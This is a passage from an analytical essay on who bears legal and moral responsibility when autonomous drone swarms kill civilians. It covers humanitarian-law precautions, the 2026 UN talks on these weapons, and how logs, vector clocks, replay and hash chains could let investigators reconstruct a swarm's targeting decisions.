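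The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) went further, arguing in *The Responsibility Gap* that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict its behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied this argument to a weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who have surrendered. He argued that blaming the programmers is unfair because they can't control what the weapon learns and may have warned that it could choose badly. Blaming the officer who sent it is also unfair if the weapon really chooses its own targets, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to answer for each death, so armies shouldn't use weapons whose killings nobody can answer for.

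Many participants in the UN talks also link control to responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) says meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon. According to an automatic UN transcript, one delegation argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon breaks humanitarian law.

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) proposed that a senior person accept responsibility beforehand, as part of the job, for whatever the weapon did. That would at least give the families of the dead someone to hold responsible. But a person can agree to take the blame without having done anything wrong, and a criminal court needs proof of fault.

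A better reply is that the drones in the valley were more predictable than the argument assumes. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, describes swarms as complex systems whose behaviour nobody can simply predict from their past behaviour, and argues that robots modelled on natural swarms inherit their risks. This description fits a flock of simple machines reacting to one another better than it fits an auction. With fixed scores and working links, engineers can compute CBBA's result in advance. Lost messages make it harder to predict which launcher two drones will both attack, but engineers can still predict that some duplicates will occur. Testers can measure how often that happens, and how often the recognition software is wrong, even if it is a neural network that nobody fully understands. A commander who has seen those figures took a known risk. The remaining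 gap concerns criminal blame for one particular death.

### Did anybody decide at all?

On a stricter view, neither the commander nor the operator decided to attack the launcher beside the farm, because a decision requires knowledge of the particular target and neither had ever seen the farm. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes a similar standard that Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, set in 2012. The person who verifies a target and starts the use of force must have time to deliberate, be trained and well informed, and be accountable, but nobody met all these conditions at 14:12.

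If literally nobody decided on the attack, Article 57 would have no decider to bind, and its duties would shrink just when people knew least about what they were attacking. Soldiers rely on an observer's report to fire artillery at places they can't see, but nobody doubts that somebody decided to fire.

The view is stronger as an account of what went wrong. The operator did decide to allow attacks on launchers without a person looking at them first. Whether that was lawful depends on what else was feasible. If a relay drone could have kept the link open, or the operator could have excluded a 500-metre strip around every farm, the approval probably fell short of the duty to verify targets and limit harm. In a desert with no people, the same approval might have been enough.

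Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks people can deliberate beforehand. The proposal borrows from advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for a weapon. For a swarm, people would first break its joint decisions into parts, run the swarm many times in simulation and study the range of results. They could slow down fast decisions in simulation to reason through each one. After an incident, lawyers could compare the swarm's actions with the directive.

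This gives people the time that Asaro's standard demands, but not the information about the yard. Devitt also concedes that a contract may not fully explain emergent behaviour, and leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough. The medical comparison is also weak because patients accept risks to their own bodies, while the farm workers had no say in what the commander signed. A directive is therefore easier to defend if it allows attacks only where the missing information matters little, such as on warships far from shipping lanes.

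### Spreading responsibility

Marcus Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility*, divides responsibility between the commanders who use a weapon and the people who develop it. Armies already do something similar with soldiers, whose conduct depends partly on their training and orders. The table supports this approach, because each person in it could have changed something that the deaths depended on.

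Sharing responsibility for an attack risks leaving nobody responsible. The commander can say that the weights were supposed to protect civilians, and the weights officer can say that the operator was supposed to choose an empty area. The operator can say that he trusted the recognition software, and the developer can point to the manual, which warned against using it near buildings. Each may have relied on the others in good faith, but nobody checked for people in the yard. Shared responsibility therefore works only if the armed force assigns each check to a named person before the mission and makes somebody responsible for whether the checks together are enough. That person should be the commander, who can refuse to launch.

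The officer who chose the weights for this mission is naturally one of "those who plan". It is a stretch to include a developer who finished the software a year earlier, perhaps in peacetime. Article 36 of the Protocol instead requires states to review new weapons before using them, and the review should identify any dangerous default behaviour when links are lost. Suing the company may not help either, because in the United States a contractor often has a defence if it built the equipment to government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew of.

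### The state as the answer

Under the law of state responsibility, a state can be responsible for a violation even if no single person is to blame. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and, where appropriate, requires it to pay compensation for violations. A court could ask whether the force as a whole took feasible precautions. It could then find that several small failures together amounted to a violation, even if none of the people in the table had done enough to deserve punishment.

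However, the state owes nothing under this rule if everybody did what was feasible and the workers died anyway. Families also seldom have a court where they can bring such a claim. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) proposes making states liable for serious violations that autonomous weapons cause without any person's criminal intent. This would help the families, but a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and state liability wouldn't cover armed groups with their own drones.

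State responsibility also leaves open who had a duty to look at the yard before the attack. On that point, a modified version of the first answer fits the treaty text best. The person who authorized the force decided on the attack and the people who fixed its limits planned it, while the bidding drones did neither.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch any attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage. The statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read this awareness requirement as virtual certainty,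 so awareness of a risk isn't enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which applied different law, accepted recklessness in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić for attacks on civilians in Sarajevo.

Large swarms make this distinction harder to apply. Suppose one in ten of the objects a swarm attacks turns out to be civilian, the errors are independent and the commander knows the rate. For a single attack, the risk of a mistake is 10%. For 50 attacks, the probability of at least one is

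$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%.$$

The commander is then virtually certain that the swarm will hit something civilian but doesn't know what or where. A defence lawyer would argue that the commander aimed all 50 attacks at launchers, while a prosecutor would argue that the chosen method was bound to hit something else. The figures are strong evidence of poor precautions and may also show that the attack was indiscriminate. They are weaker evidence of an intention to attack civilians.

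Command responsibility covers crimes that a commander didn't order. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Devitt uses the term more broadly, for meeting the conditions of both moral and legal responsibility, such as being free to decide and able to foresee the result. The criminal rule is narrower because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If the operator knew that families were sheltering at the farm and approved the area anyway, a commander who ignored warnings about this could be liable too. A drone can't have a criminal state of mind, so if nobody in the unit had one either, there is no crime for which the commander could be held responsible under this rule.

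Treating the drones as subordinates wouldn't solve this, because a commander can ground a drone but can't punish it or deter the others. It is simpler to ask what the commander personally did wrong. If the last three missions all produced accidental second strikes and the commander changed nothing, the commander failed to take adequate precautions. Showing that failure requires records of the missions.

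### One attack or six?

Article 49 does not define the size of an attack. If six drones destroy six launchers on one approval, that might count as one attack or six, and the count affects how people weigh the harm.

| Situation | Weighed strike by strike | Weighed together |
|---|---|---|
| Five launchers in open fields and one beside a school | Four expected deaths for one launcher | Four expected deaths for six launchers |
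| Two strikes that each close one of a village's two roads | Little harm from either | A village cut off from its hospital |

A planner who assesses all six strikes together can overlook the harm from the strike beside the school, while one who assesses each strike separately misses the combined harm to the village. When they joined the Protocol, the United Kingdom and several other states declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack considered as a whole. That supports adding up the advantage of all six strikes, but then the planner has to add up the harm as well. Article 51 also limits this approach by prohibiting bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one.

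The safest reading of the law is that a planner must assess whether each strike is justifiable and whether the whole set is. Drones that score only their own tasks can't assess the whole set, so the person who gives the approval has to do it beforehand, which requires a maximum number of attacks.

In *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 raised the related worry that if "an attack" can cover more and more uses of force over a wider area, one human judgment could replace many without any change to the treaty. It is tempting to count a swarm's strikes as one attack because the swarm has a single name, launch and mission order, even though it may strike in twenty places.

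### A second strike that nobody planned

Suppose A never hears that B has won, and also hits the launcher. The first assessment probably doesn't cover the second strike, even though the target and the approval are the same. If each drone has an 80% chance of destroying the launcher, the first adds 80 percentage points to the chance of success and the second only 16, because it matters only when the first fails. If both strikes endanger the farm equally, the second does so for a fifth of the advantage, or for none if the launcher is already burning.

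A planner who meant to send two drones would have weighed 96% against the danger from two explosions, but nobody did this for the accidental pair. The scene may also have changed since the first strike. If the launcher's crew are now wounded and out of the fight, the law protects them from attack.

The second strike therefore needs its own assessment, but with the link down nobody may be able to make one. The duty to cancel applies once the problem "becomes apparent", and the burning launcher is visible only through A's camera. This doesn't excuse the planners, because they knew the link might fail. They can program A to look for signs of an earlier strike and hold back if it finds any. They can also estimate the number of duplicate strikes in advance. In the auctions that Otte and colleagues studied, up to a quarter of awarded tasks ended up with two visitors. A planner who expects that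 rate should weigh the danger from 125 strikes for every 100 targets, and should call off the mission if only the danger from 100 strikes would be acceptable.

### What the UN talks have settled

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In early September 2026, their expert group adopted a report containing elements of a possible instrument. Nearly 130 countries agreed to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch argues in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text doesn't reflect all the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations.

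The text became weaker during the negotiations. In the last week, the chair removed a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other things. Some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). On the final day, US and Russian diplomats had further safeguards deleted, according to a *Washington Post* report summarized for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026). These safeguards included requirements for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for people to review military targets identified by AI before a strike. The review requirement could have settled the case in the valley, because somebody would have had to look at the launcher before B attacked it.

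Supporters of a treaty had wide backing before the CCW's review conference in November. On October 29, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution, and Peru's ambassador had proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But the CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, as JURIST reports.

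Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the final night of talks. At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. The expert group therefore has until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument that may or may not be legally binding. Until then, Articles 49 and 57 remain the main rules for deciding who is responsible for a swarm's attack.

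In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) repeated its call for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to objectives that are military by nature. Under that limit, an autonomous weapon could not attack a farm truck carrying ammunition, because the truck is military only through its use.

The descriptions of these weapons in the December 2025 draft and the September report both cover "one or more weapons", so a swarm can fall within them, although neither the draft nor the report's descriptive paragraph mentions swarms. The December draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the September report requires only that they are "operating together". The chair considered the two phrases equivalent, but Aurel Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*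 (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network, one machine may spot a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change from case to case. What counts as the weapon system then changes too, and it is not always possible to say in advance what belongs to it. The description also depends on what the combination can do, so it might include a drone that only passes on sightings. States might then have to review that drone as part of a weapon.

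The December draft has two measures that matter for auctions. People should limit the number of engagements that a system can carry out autonomously, and the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. The draft doesn't specify whether the system is the whole swarm or each drone. A limit of six would allow six attacks if the swarm is one system, but even a limit of one would allow a hundred drones to make a hundred attacks if each is a separate system. The draft also doesn't specify whether passing a target from one drone to another counts as a significant change.

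## Can investigators reconstruct why a drone attacked a particular target?

Nobody was in contact with the swarm in the valley when drone B destroyed the launcher beside the farm. Investigators could find the crater, the operator's approval and the commander's orders, but they would depend on the drones' records for what happened between 14:05 and 14:12. Those records can explain the attack only if the drones stored the right data and enough of it survived.

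### What a record has to hold

| Record | What it helps explain | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data, and detections with their confidence | Why the software classified the object as a launcher | The drone that saw it |
| Scores, including those of rejected options | Why this target and not another | Each drone that calculated them |
| Bids sent and received, and lists of winners | Why this drone | Senders and receivers |
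| Versions of the software, map and weights | Which rules produced the scores | The base, and each drone that received an update |
| Approvals, with the pictures behind them | Who allowed the attack, and on what information | The control station |
| State of each link, and missed messages | What a drone could have learned from others | The drones at both ends |

Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, proposes a useful test for a decision record. An independent engineer should be able to tell from the record what the robot did, what alternatives it had and why it preferred this one. Temel's software also stores what would have changed the choice. In one simulated case, a warehouse robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away, and the record showed that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least two metres away. About 98% of 500 simulated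 decisions passed the test, but Temel chose how often parts of the record would fail, so the figure mostly reflects that choice.

No single drone holds all the information listed in the table. In the three-drone auction, B passes on only the highest bid for each site, so A never receives C's bid of 5 for site 1. A's list shows B's bid for site 2, but not the position, battery level and map that B used to calculate it.

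Drones also delete old information. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) describes a swarm in which a destroyed drone's claims disappear from the survivors' tables within a limited time, so the survivors may return with no trace of that drone in their tables. Each drone therefore needs a separate log that keeps old entries.

A drone should also log every check-in it expected but did not receive. Devitt suggests that an autonomous vehicle's logbook could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes. That would make the log easier to read, but a period when an expected message failed to arrive can look uneventful.

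### Which claim came first?

Clock times are a poor guide to the order of events in an auction. A cheap quartz clock may drift by about 0.07 seconds an hour, so after an hour without GPS, two clocks drifting in opposite directions may differ by about 0.14 seconds. In the asynchronous CBBA test by Johnson and colleagues, most messages passed within a tenth of a second, so this much drift could scramble the recorded order of most of the auction.

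*Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) showed how to order events without a shared clock. One event "happened before" another if the same machine did them in that order, if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Neither can then have influenced the other, though they may have occurred at different times.

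Vector clocks, which Colin Fidge and Friedemann Mattern developed independently in the 1980s, let investigators read these relations from the logs. Each drone keeps a counter for every drone in the team. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches all the counters to every message. When it receives a message, it first keeps the higher value of each counter and then adds one to its own. Leaving A out, the counters in the broken-link case are:

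| Event | Counters (B, C) |
|---|---|
| B sends its bid of 8 for site 1 | 1, 0 |
| C sends its bid of 5 for site 1 | 0, 1 |
| B receives C's bid | 2, 1 |
| C receives B's bid | 1, 2 |
| The link fails, and B claims site 2 | 3, 1 |
| C claims site 2 | 1, 3 |

One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. B's bid for site 1, at (1, 0), therefore happened before C's claim on site 2, at (1, 3), and may have influenced it. B's claim on site 2, at (3, 1), and C's, at (1, 3), are concurrent, so C had not received B's claim when it made its own.

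Lamport clocks use a single counter per machine, so both claims would get the number 3. A tie-break could put B's claim first, but that order would be arbitrary. An investigator who mistook it for the real sequence might conclude that C had overridden an earlier claim.

CBBA already provides part of this information, because each drone stores the time of its latest news from every other drone. But the drone overwrites these times as new messages arrive, so they help an investigator only if it saves a copy with each decision.

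### Recovering a lost drone's choice

Suppose C was a one-way weapon and its log is gone. The logs of A and B show B's claim on site 2, and B's log shows C's bid of 5 for site 1 and no later messages from C. Neither log shows that C also chose site 2.

Investigators may be able to recover that choice by replay, running C's software again with the inputs it had. They calculate its scores as 5, 4 and 3 from C's last reported position and the map it carried. They also need to know whether C received B's bid of 8 for site 1, but B's log shows only that B sent it. The replay sends C to site 2 if it received the bid and to site 1 if it didn't. A second crater at site 2 or an acknowledgement from C in B's log would settle the question.

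The calculated scores don't have to be exact. Once C has given up site 1, it chooses site 2 as long as site 2 scores higher than site 3. Site 2's score of 4 and site 3's score of 3 could each be wrong by almost half a point without changing the result. Investigators should report this margin, because a replay whose result depends on a tiny difference is weak evidence.

Missing sensor data is harder to deal with. If C's camera detected something that changed C's scores, and C never reported it, investigators can't feed that detection into the program.

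Software can behave differently from one run to the next, even with the same inputs. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. In its example, the program that detects objects takes slightly longer than usual, so the planner works from the second camera image instead of the third. If the older image causes a fault, the fault may not reappear when engineers repeat the test. According to *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026), network delays and the order in which messages arrive add further variation when the software runs on several machines.

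Huang and colleagues solve this by having each component read its inputs and write its outputs only at fixed times. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) obtained identical simulation results on different types of processor, so investigators might not need the drone's own hardware. With such tools, an investigator's runs would agree with one another, but they would match the flight only if the drone followed the same timing rules in the air or logged the order in which it handled its inputs.

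Some allocation methods, such as the genetic algorithm, also change their plans at random. Investigators can repeat these changes if they have the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence. Without it, they could run the program many times to estimate the probability that C would choose site 2, but that wouldn't establish what C did. A neural network with fixed settings usually gives the same answer for the same image, though rounding differences between processors can change the answer when two options score almost equally. If the network continued to learn during the flight, the version that made the choice may have existed only on C.

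### Experiments in replay and explanation

Replaying logs has worked well for single robots. In *Traceable World State*, Li (2026) used replay to rebuild the final recorded state, which is the software's stored description of the robot's surroundings, exactly in all 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot. Rebuilding that state doesn't show why the robot chose an action. The method also assumes that only one program writes the log, whereas a swarm produces many logs.

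In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) studied teams of simulated robots that each act on their own observations. Their software combines the robots' records into a diagram that shows the order of tasks only where the records establish it. Where the order is uncertain, the software's written explanations use "may". For example, task A must be complete before two robots do task C, and task B may also need to be complete.

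In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of six questions correctly with these summaries, compared with 3.1 with a separate chart for each robot. But in a warehouse test with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions the software listed were uncertain. The explanations also draw on many simulated runs, so they describe what a team tends to do. An investigator needs the reason for one attack and may not have the attacking drone's record.

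### Getting the record home

A one-way drone has to send its record before the attack. These are rough sizes, using Temel's figures for decision records and the same link of 10,000 bits a second as in the example with the fighter pilot:

| Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Short signed digest of one decision | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds |
| Full record of one decision | 2,000–5,000 bytes | 1.6–4 seconds |
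| One hour of full records, ten a second | 70–175 million bytes | 16–39 hours |
| One hour of video | 1.8 billion bytes | 17 days |

A digest could hold the target, the winning score, the next-best option, the versions of the software and weights, and the counters for a small team. For 100 drones, the counters alone would take up about 400 bytes.

In the broken-link case, however, neither C's digest nor its bid would have reached B, because both needed the same link. If B had received the digest, it would have had a record of C's claim, and the drones could have resolved the conflict. Digests therefore work best for drones that stay in contact until shortly before they attack. For other drones, designers would need another way to recover the records, such as a small memory unit that the drone drops before its final approach.

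A snapshot taken before launch can preserve the software, weights, map, target list and random seed without using radio time. These may fill several gigabytes, but drones with identical software can share one stored copy. Storage on the ground is a minor problem, since an hour of full records and video from 100 drones would take up only about 200 gigabytes.

### Captured and altered logs

An enemy who captures a drone could learn from its log which targets it was assigned and how it behaves when it loses communications. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the drone encrypt each entry with a public key and keeping the matching private key at the base, so that the drone can't read its own entries back. Erasing the memory on capture gives more protection but destroys the evidence investigators would need.

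Logs that do return need protection against later changes. In a hash chain, each entry $r_i$ gets a short fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i).$$

The hash function $H$ turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint also depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. In Li's tests, this method detected all 412 deliberate corruptions. But anyone who can replace the whole log can calculate a new chain of fingerprints, and only a fingerprint stored elsewhere would reveal the replacement.

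That matters most when the log's operator is also a party to the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) warns against relying on the operator's own guarantee in that situation. An armed force is in this position after its drones kill civilians. It could give the last fingerprint to an outside body as soon as the drones land, without revealing the log's contents.

In *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose signed records for robots that change roles. If a robot gives up its role because of a low battery, the record includes the battery reading, signed by the sensor, and the robot's own signature. A change to a role with more privileges also needs the operator's signature. An auditor can check the record later without contacting the robots. In simulations with up to 100 robots, the checks added only milliseconds. A similar record could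 show why A handed the rocket launcher to B, but as with a signed bid, the signature wouldn't prove that the battery reading was true.

The team can keep one agreed log only while enough drones can communicate. In a team of ten, the method tolerates up to three faulty drones, but seven have to confirm each entry. If the team splits into two groups of five, neither group can add to the shared log, so each drone has to keep its own entries until the groups reconnect.

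### What must states investigate and record?

Customary law requires states to investigate alleged war crimes by their own forces, and Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches. Neither rule specifies what a weapon must record. An accidental second strike may not look like a war crime, so it may not trigger an investigation. Without logs, people may never discover that it was accidental.

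Human rights law can add to these duties. In 2009, a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two fuel tankers near Kunduz, which killed many civilians. In *Hanan v. Germany* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had a duty to investigate and had fulfilled it. The Kunduz investigators could use recordings of the radio traffic between the command post and the pilots, and infrared video from the aircraft. Drones that assign attacks by auction produce no such radio conversation, so investigators would have to use the drones' bids and lists instead.

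The Kunduz judgment came more than 11 years after the strike. By comparison, the EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, and it exempts purely military systems.

Military policies on AI often call for traceability, including the US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles and NATO's 2021 AI strategy. A US-led political declaration from 2023 calls for design procedures and documentation that defence personnel can audit. These texts deal mainly with how people develop and document a system, so a well-documented swarm could still delete its bids after every flight.

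Civil aviation has much firmer rules, which require airliners to carry recorders that can survive a crash. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), people trust these recorders because someone other than the operator builds and seals them, and an independent investigator controls how they are opened and read. A log written by the operator's own software lacks this independence, as does a logbook kept by the crew. A crash-proof recorder weighs several kilograms, too much for many small drones, but a sealed security chip could at least confirm which software was running.

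The purpose of an investigation also affects what people are willing to tell investigators. International rules limit civil air accident investigations to preventing further accidents, whereas a war crimes inquiry may end in a prosecution. Investigators need people's accounts as well as recorded data. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident with a wearable robot and had volunteers investigate it. The investigation combined interviews with data from an "ethical black box", a recorder for robots. After a swarm attack, investigators would need to interview the officer who set the weights and the operator who approved the area.

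### Explaining an assignment and justifying an attack

If every log from the valley survives, investigators can see that B bid 41 for the launcher and A bid 38, because B was closer, and that the approval was valid until 15:00. This explains why B got the task, but to judge whether the attack was lawful, investigators still have to apply the rules on precautions and proportionality. If the score had no term for danger to civilians, they can't tell from the logs how anyone weighed that danger against the value of the launcher.

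A missing log doesn't make an attack unlawful, either. If the launcher had stood in an empty desert, pictures from before and after the strike might be enough to justify it, even if nobody could find out why B went instead of A.

Investigators also have to separate what the drones recorded from what people knew, because commanders are legally judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Suppose B's camera recorded two people in the yard, but the image never left the drone. The image doesn't prove that the operator knowingly accepted their deaths, but it raises the question of why the planners let B attack without a link and without checking for people.

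Longo warns that traceability requirements may demonstrate control only on paper. An entry that reads "approved, 13:50" looks the same whether the operator studied the valley for ten minutes or a few seconds. The log should therefore include what was on the screen, for how long, and what other options the operator had. Investigators would still have to ask the operator why an area with farms seemed acceptable.
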